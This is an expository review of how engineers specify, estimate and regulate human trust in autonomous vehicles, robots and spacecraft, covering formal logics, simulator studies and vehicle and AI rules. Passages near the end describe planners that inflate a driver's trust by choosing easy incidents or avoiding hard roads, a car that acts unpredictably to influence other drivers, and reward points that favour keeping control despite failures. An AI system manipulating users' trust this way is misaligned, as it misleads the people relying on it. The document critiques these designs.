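The arrows on the head-up display are an example of what Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call an assurance, which is any property or behaviour of a system that can raise or lower a user's trust. They survey assurances that designers program in deliberately to calibrate trust. (They leave out proofs and certificates, which seldom mean much to users.)

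Their running example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while a pursuer tries to catch it. The vehicle has only patchy data about where the pursuer is, from roadside sensors that sometimes give false alarms. A human supervisor can approve or reject its plans. One possible assurance is for the vehicle to report its chance of escape. A testable requirement might be:

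*In 200 simulated trips for which the vehicle reports a 90% chance of escape, it escapes between 172 and 188 times.*

An accurate report would pass this test about 95% of the time. If the true chance of escape were only 80%, the report would pass about 2% of the time.

But a useless report can also pass this test. If the vehicle escapes on 90% of all trips, it can report 90% every time and be accurate on average, but the supervisor learns nothing about which routes are dangerous. The engineer should therefore also require the report to distinguish safer routes from riskier ones. A simulation also tests the report only against simulated pursuers, and real pursuers may be cleverer.

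Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that assurances can't guarantee what users do. For example, a supervisor in a hurry may approve a route with a 60% chance of escape. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend targeting users' behaviour more than their trust, partly because of an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues. In that experiment, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported without a matching change in how they used the system.

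Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish assurances by how closely they are tied to the system's main job. Removing a report to the user wouldn't change how the vehicle drives. But they also describe a vehicle by Kahn and colleagues that slows down when a collision seems more likely, and this caution is both part of its driving and a signal to the user. Designers have to build in this kind of assurance early, while they can add a display later. Israelsen and Ahmed expect assurances that are part of the main job to be stronger because such assurances depend less on how people react. That is plausible for safety, but a passenger may still mistake the car's caution for a fault.

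### Rules for social norms

Some behaviour makes people distrust a machine even though it endangers nobody, such as a robot that films a patient who is getting dressed. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that systems used in emergencies need requirements for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, or SLEEC for short. They want designers to include these from the beginning, not add them afterwards. A rule of this kind for the hospital robot might be:

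*When the robot meets an undressed patient, it switches off its camera and waits until the patient has gone, unless it is carrying urgent medicine.*

A tester could check the rule by staging the situation with actors, but a robot with its camera off may be unable to tell that the patient has gone. The rule also doesn't cover what the robot should do if it is carrying urgent medicine. If it drives on with the camera off, it may pass people closer than the required 0.8 metres, and if it leaves the camera on, it ignores the patient's privacy. An engineer could solve this by adding a distance sensor that records no images, but each new exception can conflict with rules she has already written.

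People also disagree about norms. Suppose 60% of patients want the robot to wait and 40% would rather it drove past quickly than stood outside the door. Any fixed rule will go against the wishes of at least 40%. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest letting people express their preferences and having the system adapt. That could work for a patient who stays on the ward for a week, but it's less practical for someone who meets the robot once in a corridor, or for an emergency in which the usual norms no longer apply.

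### Readiness levels for trust

Requirements can also specify who must accept a system before it moves to the next stage. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, proposed a scale for spacecraft with nine Trust Readiness Levels:

| Level | Who must find the system's performance acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, at level 4 in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
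| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in real operation |
| 8 | An operator, in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

Their example is a neural network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. At level 7, an operator finds its performance acceptable for a set of planned tasks in orbit. At level 9, operators accept it universally and ask to use it.

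The scale requires developers to involve operators before launch and to test beyond easy conditions. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for "acceptable". One operator may accept a docking system that fails once in a hundred attempts, while another wouldn't accept one failure in ten thousand. Level 9 is also hard to establish. If a tester asks 40 randomly chosen operators from a large community and all of them accept the system, she can be 95% confident only that more than about 93% of the community would. If one of the 40 refuses, even for a poor reason, the system fails to reach Level 9.

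An operator can also accept a bad system. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add a separate scale for the technical readiness of the autonomy, and regard high trust in an unready system as overconfidence. But, as with trust ratings and success rates, equal scores on the two scales don't show that trust is calibrated. They present the levels as a starting point and ask for reports of how the levels work in practice.

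Engineers can also gather evidence more safely by letting the software decide what it would do without letting it act. NASA gradually introduced AEGIS, a program that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments. Operators let it do more and more of the planning before it made observations itself. It first ran on the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years into the mission, when the team could accept more risk. It later went into routine use on Curiosity and became part of the main mission of Perseverance. Similarly, two satellites might fly 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 kilometre apart, so a mistake would not cause a collision.

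### When requirements conflict

Abeywickrama and colleagues write that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust", and give the example of an automated car in a market square where people wander across the road. The car would be safest if it waited until the way was clear. Suppose it needs a gap of ten seconds and people cross at random. If someone crosses every three seconds on average, the car will wait a little over a minute, but if someone crosses every second, it will wait about six hours.

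Passengers would hardly trust such a car to reach their destination. The roadmap suggests creeping forward instead, which involves some risk but may let the car make progress. At half a metre per second, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 6 centimetres, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. It would take an experiment to find out whether people in the square would trust a car that creeps towards them, and the roadmap doesn't report one.

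The Air Force resolved this kind of conflict by ranking its requirements. That suits a system for which doing nothing is nearly always acceptable, since the pilot is usually flying well. A hospital robot has no such default, because if it stops whenever it is unsure, it may block a corridor that an emergency team needs. Its designers have to weigh delay against risk, and the right balance may differ between a wide corridor and a narrow one. The same problem occurs with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

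### What a specification leaves out

People fill gaps in instructions with common sense, but engineers can't rely on a program to do this. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a specification for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. When engineers asked a program to generate a controller from it, the program reported that none was possible. The specification didn't rule out a wall moving and hitting the robot, so the engineers had to add the assumption that walls stay still.

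That gap was easy to find because the program failed, but a missing assumption about people may cause no error. The table for the hospital robot omits visitors, who have never seen the ward screen and may not know that they can push the robot. It also omits the case of a nurse who walks backwards while pulling a bed. An engineer can add such cases as she discovers them, but a longer specification is harder to check. In one example from the roadmap, the specification for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body, had to become much more complex just to remove one false result from the analysis.

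A specification can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a robot of the same model runs over someone's foot in another hospital. Staff hear about it and begin stopping their own robot in corridors, which pushes needless stops above the 5% limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that a fall in trust might require changes in a system's behaviour even if the system is perfectly safe. The hospital could make the robot drive more slowly, but it should first find out whether the staff's caution is justified. If the other robot ran the same software, it may be, and the requirement for corridor behaviour may need revising. If a broken wheel caused the accident, showing staff the inspection results for their own robot may be enough.

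Improvements can also lower trust. A software update that helps the robot detect more obstacles may also make it stop more often, and staff may conclude that the robot has got worse. Engineers who compare only the text of two specifications can miss such effects. Changing the passing distance from 0.8 to 1.2 metres alters a single number, but in a corridor 2 metres wide it could make the robot stop for nearly everyone. The roadmap therefore calls for tools that compare how systems would behave under each version and estimate the effect on trust.

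### When should a system rely on its user?

A system that shares control with a person also has to estimate what that person can do. Israelsen and Ahmed leave this out of their survey, and the roadmap treats it mainly as a problem of modelling people. The ground-collision system uses a simple rule instead of trying to detect whether the pilot is conscious or disoriented. It leaves him in control until the aircraft is so close to hitting the ground that hardly any competent pilot would have let it get there.

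This works because pilots have similar training and the system can wait until the last moment. Users of other machines differ much more. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention a powered mobility device for disabled children, which must give less help as a child's skills develop. Suppose the device can take over the steering at a doorway, and a collision is 20 times as bad as a needless takeover. If a takeover always prevents the collision, the device should take over whenever the chance of a collision is above 1/21, or about 5%.

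The chance of a collision is hard to estimate. Suppose a girl hit the door frame in 15 of her first 100 attempts and in 2 of her next 100. The average over all 200 is 8.5%, so a device that used it would keep taking over long after she had learned to steer. A device that used only the last 20 attempts would adapt faster, but even at her new rate of 2%, she has a 33% chance of at least one collision in 20 attempts. One collision would put the estimate at 5% or more, and the device would take over again. Once it takes over at every doorway, it gets no new evidence of how well she can steer.

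A requirement could therefore limit both errors. For example, the device might have to let the child steer through at least one doorway in ten on her own, at a speed too low to hurt her. It might also have to take over at no more than 5% of the doorways she could have managed alone. Testing the second limit is hard because nobody sees what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers could estimate the rate of unnecessary takeovers by having similar children steer through the same doorways unaided, at a safe speed.

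Adults' abilities can also change within a day, such as when a nurse reaches the end of a night shift. A robot might try to judge from her face whether she is too stressed to give it sensible instructions. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Even where the exception applies, an estimate based on a tired face could easily be wrong.

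The hospital robot often doesn't need to judge who is pushing it. A confused patient might push it towards a staircase, so it should refuse to roll near stairs. Everywhere else it can give way to anyone, since wrongly obeying a patient usually just makes a linen delivery late, while wrongly resisting a nurse could delay an emergency team.

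## Can a condition on a user's trust be written in formal logic?

Researchers have built a formal language for stating conditions on an estimate of a driver's trust, and a way for a car to make that estimate and check them. Such a condition would have to hold on every trip, including trips with drivers whom nobody has questioned, whereas a drill that tests hospital staff's trust covers only the people who take part and the day it takes place. Any proof that the condition holds is about the estimate, so it applies to the driver's actual trust only if the estimate is right.

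### Estimating trust from what a driver does

A car can measure its position on the map but not how much its driver trusts it. Engineers often model this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that part of the situation is hidden, so the car has to assign probabilities to what it might be. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the latest events, not on anything earlier.

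Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a POMDP for a car that chooses its own route while a driver supervises. It has these parts:

- **State:** the car's position, which it knows, and the driver's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it doesn't.
- **Action:** the road the car takes next.
- **Observation:** what the car meets on that road (a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck), whether the driver takes over, and whether the car copes.
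- **Probabilities:** how likely each observation is at each level of trust, and how trust changes after it.

The estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each level of trust. Here is an example of one update, with invented numbers and only three levels. The car approaches a pedestrian, the driver leaves it in control, and it stops safely.

| | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
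| Estimate beforehand | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance that such a driver doesn't take over | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Estimate after she doesn't take over | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Estimate after the car stops safely | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The car gets the third row by multiplying the first two rows and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The last row is based on the assumption that a fifth of the drivers with low or medium trust move up one level when they see the car succeed. If the driver had taken over instead, the probability of high trust would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.13.

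The update formula in Yu and colleagues' preprint averages over everything the car might have observed instead of using what it did observe. This gives a forecast, so the car's estimate of the driver's trust would be the same whether or not the driver took the wheel. This may be a mistake in the write-up, since elsewhere the paper has the car update its estimate after each observation.

The probabilities come from an earlier project, *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022), in which 100 people each watched online videos of nine incidents. Participants said whether they would take over and rated their trust after each incident. Trust tended to rise when they left the car in control, and to stay the same or fall when they took over. A model that included trust fitted their takeover decisions better than one that used only the type of incident.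 For ethical reasons, none of the videos showed a crash or a near-crash, so the data can't show how much trust a driver loses when the car fails, which is one of the main inputs a planner needs.

### Operators for time

Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define them over a sequence of steps:

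- **Next P:** P holds at the next step.
- **Eventually P:** P holds now or at some later step.
- **Always P:** P holds now and at every later step.
- **P until Q:** Q holds now or at some later step, and P holds at every step before that.

Engineers can combine "always" and "eventually". "Always, if the alarm sounds, then eventually the robot pulls in" requires a response to every alarm. "Always eventually at the charger" means the robot keeps going back to its charger.

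In formal logic, "until" differs from its everyday meaning in two ways. "The robot waits until the nurse opens the door" requires the nurse to open the door eventually, so the robot violates the formula if she never does. If the door is already open, the formula doesn't require the robot to wait at all. The second difference causes a problem in Yu and colleagues' main example.

### Conditions on the estimate

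Most robot specifications use statements that a sensor can check, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", but no sensor can check whether the driver trusts the car. Yu and colleagues therefore use syntactically co-safe linear distribution temporal logic, which also allows statements about the estimate of the driver's trust. "Distribution" refers to the list of probabilities that makes up this estimate. "Co-safe" means that if a trip satisfies a formula, it does so after a finite number of steps. The logic therefore has no "always", so an engineer can't use it to require that trust never becomes low. She can require that trust doesn't become low until the car arrives, which is enough for a single trip.

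Suppose the car's estimate for trust levels 1 to 7 is

(0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20)

Yu and colleagues say that trust is high if levels 6 and 7 together have a probability of at least 0.5. In this estimate, those levels have 0.55, so "high trust" holds. This condition differs from requiring a high average. The estimate averages 5.38, as does one with 0.62 on level 5 and 0.38 on level 6, but "high trust" doesn't hold for the second because only 0.38 is on the top two levels.

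The condition describes the car's estimate of the driver's trust, so it can hold even when her trust is not high. In the example, "high trust" holds although the car estimates a 45% chance that her trust is 5 or lower. An engineer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold to 0.9, but the car may then have to observe the driver for a long time before the estimated probability can reach that level.

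### What the route formula requires

In Yu and colleagues' example, the car has to visit three junctions, G, J and L, in that order. They want the driver's trust never to be too low on the way, and probably to be high when the car reaches L. With the symbols put into words, their formula is

(not LOW) until eventually (at G, and eventually (at J, and eventually (at L, and HIGH)))

This formula doesn't rule out low trust. Here, "the task" means everything after the first "eventually". If the car will eventually complete the task, then "eventually the task" is already true at the start of the trip, so the "until" is satisfied immediately and there are no earlier steps at which trust has to be above the limit. The formula also can't be true unless the car eventually completes the task. So "not LOW, until eventually the task" means the same as "eventually the task". The driver's estimated trust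 could be low all the way to L, and the trip would still satisfy the formula if the estimate recovered on arrival.

The definition of LOW has a separate fault. In this logic, a statement about the estimate is true when a certain number is negative. For LOW, Yu and colleagues set this number to 1 minus the probability of trust level 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the number is never negative and LOW is never true. So "not LOW" would exclude nothing, even with a correct "until".

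Both faults are easy to repair. An engineer could define LOW as a probability above 0.1 that trust is at level 1, and attach the ban to each leg of the trip:

(not LOW) until (at G, and (not LOW) until (at J, and (not LOW) until (at L, and HIGH, and not LOW)))

The inner "until" now starts only when the car reaches G, so it can't be satisfied early, and the ban covers every step up to arrival. Suppose the probability of level 1 is 0.02 when the car sets off, climbs to 0.15 between G and J, and is back at 0.02 when the car reaches L with HIGH true. This trip satisfies the original formula but not the repaired one.

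The logic already allows nested "untils", so the repair needs no new theory. But the chance of success would have to be recalculated, and it cannot rise, because every trip that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original.

The repaired formula still limits only the estimate at each step. If the estimated probability of level 1 were 0.08 at each of five junctions, LOW would never be true. Yet if the junctions were independent, the driver's trust would have a 34% chance of being at level 1 at one or more of them. The engineer could instead put the condition on trust itself and have the car calculate the probability of meeting it.

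A larger omission is that neither version limits overtrust. Both ask for high trust on arrival whatever the car can do. The logic could express a limit, for example

(not (on an icy road, and HIGH)) until at L

With this condition added, a trip would fail if the driver probably had high trust in the car on a road it couldn't handle. None of Yu and colleagues' examples include such a condition, although they warn in their introduction that an inappropriate level of trust can lead to misuse.

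### Twenty-one drivers in a simulator

To plan a route, the software turns the formula into a progress tracker, which records whether the car has visited G, then J, and then reached L with HIGH true. At each junction, the planner picks the road with the best chance of completing this sequence. It doesn't calculate that chance exactly, because there are infinitely many possible estimates of the user's trust. Instead, it calculates an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them to a target size, which Yu and colleagues set to about 0.01.

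The planner ignores distance because the formula doesn't include it. If the direct road to L gave an 80% chance of success and an hour's detour gave 81%, the planner would choose the detour. In the experiment, the researchers had the car switch to the shortest route if it hadn't arrived after 20 junctions.

Twenty-one people from a university community each made four trips in a driving simulator, taking both the planner's route and the shortest route for each of two tasks. They reported their trust from time to time by pressing buttons on the steering wheel.

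| | Computed chance of success | Drivers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.836 | 18 of 21 (0.857) |
| Task 2 | 0.729 | 17 of 21 (0.810) |

Yu and colleagues say that these results validate the approach. The results are consistent with the computed probabilities, but also with many others, since the usual 95% intervals run from 64% to 97% for the first task and from 58% to 95% for the second. Success also depended partly on the model's own estimate of trust, so the agreement only partly tests whether the drivers' trust was really high.

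The comparison with the shortest routes is weaker still. Yu and colleagues report success rates of 0.85 for the planner's routes and 0.775 for the shortest ones. But 18 and 17 successes make 35 out of 42, or 0.833, not 0.85. The reported rates would fit 34 and 31 successes out of 40, which would mean leaving out two trips. Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or report a significance test. If those counts are right, the difference is three trips. Even if the planner's route never did worse than the shortest one for the same driver and task, the result would be like three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time.

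Average trust was 4.60 on the planner's routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. The difference of 0.21 is small on a seven-point scale, and without a measure of how much drivers' ratings varied, we can't tell whether it is due to chance.

The drivers' comments may be more useful. Seeing the car handle the same kind of incident several times didn't always raise their trust, and when trust stayed low for long, it was hard to regain. Some said they might have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians. This planner can't change when the car brakes, because it chooses only the roads.

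### Competence, willingness and dependence

A single number for trust doesn't show what a person trusts a system to do, or why. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, built a logic that separates several kinds of trust, called probabilistic rational temporal logic or PRTL\*. It has operators for

- competence, where A believes that B is able to bring about a result,
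- disposition, where A believes that B is willing to, and
- dependence, where A needs B for the result, or is better off relying on B.

Their running example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40. He can then give her half or keep everything. Suppose she has invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be a long-term investor or an opportunist. A long-term investor will in fact share at this point and an opportunist won't, but Alice thinks a long-term investor shares only three times out of four.

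| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far does Alice trust Bob's ability to share? | 1 | He can share whichever type he is |
| How far does she trust his willingness to share? | 1/2 | Only an investor will |
| How likely does she think it is that he will share? | 3/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 |

The same distinction applies to machines. A passenger may be certain that a taxi's software can find the cheapest route but doubt that the company has programmed it to do so. Showing her how well it navigates wouldn't remove her doubt.

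The last two answers differ, which is odd. The operator for willingness doesn't fully describe Alice's attitude, because it uses what investors really do, which she doesn't know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an alternative based on her expectations, which would give 3/8 here. This alternative is a better fit for trust as an attitude.

Formulas can also contain beliefs about other people's trust. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is, in slightly simplified notation,

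B(Bob, ≥ 0.7) DT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.5) eventually (Bob shares)

B stands for belief and DT for trust in someone's disposition. The formula means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice trusts him to a degree of at least 0.5 to share eventually. If Bob is a robot and Alice is its user, this is a condition on the robot's estimate of how much the user trusts it.

### Why a computer can't check every formula

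Huang and colleagues prove that checking PRTL\* formulas is undecidable in general. No program can give the right answer for every system and formula, even if the formula concerns only one person's beliefs.

An ordinary model checker can finish because a finite system has a limited number of states to explore. Trust is harder to check because a person's beliefs depend on everything she has seen. If Alice and Bob play repeatedly, they keep returning to the same point in the game, but Alice's trust might be 0.50, then 0.62, then 0.58, and never take the same value twice. A program searching for the moment when her trust passes 0.9 may therefore run forever without establishing whether that moment exists.

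Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of the problem that a program can always solve:

| Version | Main restrictions | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | No "until" or "always", and only a limited number of steps ahead | At most exponential time |
| One person's trust | No trust about trust, and whether a condition holds may depend only on which states she thinks possible, not on how likely they are | A polynomial amount of memory |
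| Certainty | Only formulas about becoming certain of something that stays true | Polynomial time |

The certainty version could check, for instance, that whenever a taxi has parked for good, the passenger has at least a 95% chance of eventually being certain that it has. It can't handle a condition such as "trust of at least 0.6", but the bounded version can. That makes the bounded version the most useful of the three for calibrated trust, and Huang and colleagues suggest implementing it next. Checking may still be slow, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. If a person can observe ten different things at each step, there are 1,000 possible histories after three steps and ten billion after ten.

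### Other ways to plan around people

Planners used estimates of trust before anyone wrote trust into a logical formula. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) describes a team of robots that must reach a set of destinations without colliding. Temporal logic expresses these requirements, and the planner uses an estimate of the operator's trust in each robot to assign more destinations to the robots she trusts more.

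Their system also asks the operator to take over planning when she trusts a robot more, whereas most systems hand control to the operator when trust falls. The robots plan on a coarse grid and treat a whole square as blocked even if an obstacle fills only a corner of it. An operator who trusts a robot can guide it through the free part of the square, which is quicker but riskier. This makes sense only if she has good reasons to trust the robot, but the logical specification of destinations and collisions doesn't require that.

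*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) ties a human factor more closely to a formal guarantee, although the factor isn't trust. A rescue robot finds a fallen person during an evacuation and must either ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional responder. The hidden factor is whether the survivor feels part of the same group as the victim, which makes the survivor more likely to agree. Software calculates a strategy that keeps the expected cost low while meeting a safety requirement with at least a given probability.

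Suppose the victim must get help within five minutes with a probability of at least 0.9. If the robot estimates that a survivor standing beside her will agree to help with probability 0.92, it can ask him and spare the responder for someone else. But if the true probability is 0.7, the robot has broken the requirement even though its calculation was correct. Lestingi and colleagues state that their guarantees hold under the model's assumptions.

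Lestingi and colleagues tested the robot only in simulation. With 800 evacuees and nine responders, the evacuation was faster than when the robot always asked survivors. It was about as fast as when the robot always called responders, though it called them less often. The robot's predictions of whether help would arrive in time had precision and recall above 93%. But the researchers trained its predictor of group feeling on runs of the same simulator, and real survivors may differ from the simulated ones.

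One of their results shows why the content of the requirement matters. With two victims, one of them a child, a strategy that only had to complete a rescue didn't reliably save the child first. When the researchers added the child's priority to the safety requirement, the resulting strategy saved the child first much more often and took only slightly longer.

### A car that gives up some trust on purpose

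*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as one aim to balance against others. In the paper, an automated car repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If she learns that it always gives way, she stops letting it in. The car therefore tracks her hidden belief about whether it will yield, and can act less predictably so that she drives more cautiously.

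Thirty people each drove 20 simulated merges against three versions of the car. These are their median ratings from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

People took advantage of the predictable car more and more as the merges went on. The switching car got them to yield about as well as the unpredictable one did. They trusted it more than the unpredictable car but much less than the predictable one.

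The software doesn't use these ratings. It measures trust by how certain the driver is about what the car will do, with a small bonus if she expects it to yield. If uncertainty is measured in bits, the penalty for lost trust in Mun and colleagues' formula is 0.20 when she is 90% sure that the car will yield, 0.93 when she has no idea, and 0.28 when she is 90% sure that it won't yield. A car that everyone expects to push in therefore scores almost as well as one that everyone expects to yield. The formula mainly measures predictability, which Mayer and colleagues distinguished from trust with their example of the boss who punishes bearers of bad news.

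The car discards plans that are too risky according to its model before it weighs influence against trust, but it doesn't have to maintain a minimum level of trust. A condition like the ones Yu and colleagues use could set that minimum, for instance by requiring that the other driver be at least 80% likely to expect what the car is about to do. The other driver has a stronger claim to this protection than a passenger, because she never agreed to use the car.

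### When the model of the user is wrong

All these systems rely on assumptions about how people behave, and a proof doesn't test them. In the three-level example above, the car treated the driver's failure to take over as a sign of trust. If she is asleep and fails to react to five pedestrians in a row, the car's estimated probability of high trust rises from 0.30 to 0.86, even before it accounts for the effect of its successes. "High trust" would then hold by a large margin, though the car should be sounding an alarm. A camera that checks whether she is awake would help, but the engineer would have to anticipate the problem to include one.

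Sheng and colleagues' takeover model depends on points that they assigned to each outcome, an assumption that their own data contradict. For an oncoming truck, the car gets 1 point if it copes and 0 if it doesn't. With these values, their formula gives a takeover chance between 27% and 50%, however much the driver trusts the car. But when 22 people later each met one truck in a simulator, nobody took over. Even if the chance were only 27%, a result with no takeovers would occur about once in a thousand such experiments. The model did better at ranking the incidents, correctly predicting that drivers would take over most often for pedestrians.

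Engineers can't expect a perfect model, but they can check how much its errors would change the result. If the planner calculates an 84% chance of success, they could recalculate it with takeover rates ten percentage points higher and lower. If the chance stays above 80%, an error of that size hardly matters. If it drops to 50%, they need better data before they rely on the 84% figure.

Differences between people cause a further problem, which Yu and colleagues noticed but left for later work. An 84% chance of success could mean that each driver succeeds on 84% of her trips, or that 84% of drivers always succeed and the rest never do. The chance of success on a single trip is the same in both cases. Over ten trips, however, every driver in the first case has one or two failures on average, while in the second about one driver in six has ten, and the planner would be useless to those drivers.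 Guo and Yang's disbelievers, who reported very low trust almost throughout, suggest that such people exist.

A planner could treat a driver's type as another hidden variable. With three types and seven levels of trust, it would estimate 21 probabilities instead of seven, and it would learn the type from the driver's behavior. A cautious driver and a driver with temporarily low trust both take over often, so the planner might need many trips to tell them apart. Meanwhile, the engineer should report the chance of success for each type as well as the average.

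### Keeping trust high by avoiding hard roads

For a planner rewarded for high trust, choosing what the driver sees may be easier than driving better. In Sheng and colleagues' simulator study, two groups of 11 people took different routes with the same kinds of incident. On the trust-based route, the car met the truck first and the pedestrian last, and the other route reversed this order. People on the trust-based route took over less often, generally reported more trust, and gave more positive answers afterwards.

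The truck was easy, since the car only had to stay in its lane. Passing it is very weak evidence that the car can detect a pedestrian, but it may have made people readier to leave the car in control when a pedestrian appeared. This did no harm in the study because the car always handled the situation. It could be dangerous with a worse car, and a company that keeps the ordering secret could also be accused of manipulation. The ordering may not help for long either, since trust was falling at the end of the trust-based route and rising at the end of the other. The study doesn't show which group would have trusted the car more the next day.

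The planner's points make the problem worse. Handling a pedestrian successfully earns 3 points, failing loses 9, and manual driving earns nothing, so the car averages more points than manual driving as long as it fails less than a quarter of the time. A car that hit one pedestrian in five would still score higher by keeping control than by handing over to the driver. Sheng and colleagues assumed in their example that the car never fails, so the points created no danger there, but the same points would be unsafe for a car that can fail.

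A planner can also avoid hard situations, and it scores highest on an empty road. Suppose the car fails in one of every 1,000 incidents with a truck and one of every 50 with a pedestrian. If the planner arranges for 95% of incidents to involve trucks, the driver sees about two failures per 1,000 incidents. When she then drives through a town where the incidents involve pedestrians, the car fails in 20 per 1,000, about ten times the rate she has learned to expect.

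It would be wrong to forbid all such detours. If a driver is uneasy about the car in busy streets, taking the motorway respects her wishes, and if the car really is worse in busy streets, the detour is safer too. The harm comes when she doesn't know that the car has been avoiding them. An engineer could therefore require the car to tell her:

(not driving itself in a busy street) until (the driver has seen how well it does there, or the trip is over)

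Without "or the trip is over", a trip that never went near a busy street would break the rule if the car had shown the driver nothing. The car can check this condition from the type of street it is on and what it has displayed, without estimating anyone's trust. Engineers still have to test people to find out whether drivers understand the display and take over when they should.

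## What do laws and standards require about users' trust?

Regulators seldom require anyone to measure users' trust. Most rules require steps that should help keep trust accurate, such as plain instructions or a camera that detects when a driver looks away. Others require evidence for officials, partly in the hope that the public will trust a machine that officials have approved. The main texts are two sets of UN vehicle rules, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the EU's AI Act, proposals from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the voluntary standard IEEE 7001. Several are not yet binding.

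| Text | What it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Cars that steer and control speed while the driver supervises | In force since 22 September 2024; later amendments adopted in June 2026 |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Vehicles that drive themselves | Adopted 24 June 2026; expected in force early 2027 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Law since 20 May 2024; safety principles published in draft |
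| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk AI systems | Law since 1 August 2024; these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA's AI trustworthiness proposals | AI in aviation | Published for consultation in November 2025 |
| IEEE 7001 | Any autonomous system | Voluntary; published in 2022 |

UN vehicle regulations become binding only after governments have had a chance to object. The United Nations (2025) reported that a first set of amendments to Regulation 171, sent out in March 2025, became binding that September because no country applying the regulation had objected within six months. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a second set among the texts adopted in June 2026. At the same pace, these would become binding in early 2027.

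### Information for users

The original version of *UN Regulation No 171*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), requires manufacturers to give drivers free information about a driver-assistance system in language that a non-technical audience can understand. The information must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limits, and what the car does when the system reaches those limits. The system must also show whether it is active and warn the driver of any limit it detects ahead.

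The regulation forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about what the system can do or how automated it is. This ban covers documentation, including educational videos and website materials. For marketing, the introduction says only that manufacturers "should" avoid terms that national authorities consider misleading, so the ban might not cover a television advert. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by making it an offence for businesses to communicate in ways likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself.

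Manufacturers also have to declare to the approval authority the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. A driver who knew that her car could do this only up to 60 mph would have a good reason to watch the road especially closely at 75. But the regulation only requires the manufacturer to explain the system's capabilities and limitations to her, not to give her this figure.

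The drafters concede that neither they nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. An authority could at least test whether drivers do, for instance by asking 29 randomly chosen owners whether the car will stop for a stationary vehicle when driving at 75 mph. As in the takeover test, all 29 would have to answer correctly.

Article 13 of the AI Act sets similar duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The system must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and what foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate.

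Article 13 requires this information to reach the deployer, but not necessarily the person using the program. If a hospital files the instructions away, a nurse may never learn when the program tends to fail. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Articles 13 and 14 largely do not apply to cars and aircraft because these have their own approval rules.

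IEEE 7001, from a professional association of engineers, recognises that different people need different information. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. In plain words, level 3 for users is:

*The user can ask the system for a brief and immediate explanation of what it has just done.*

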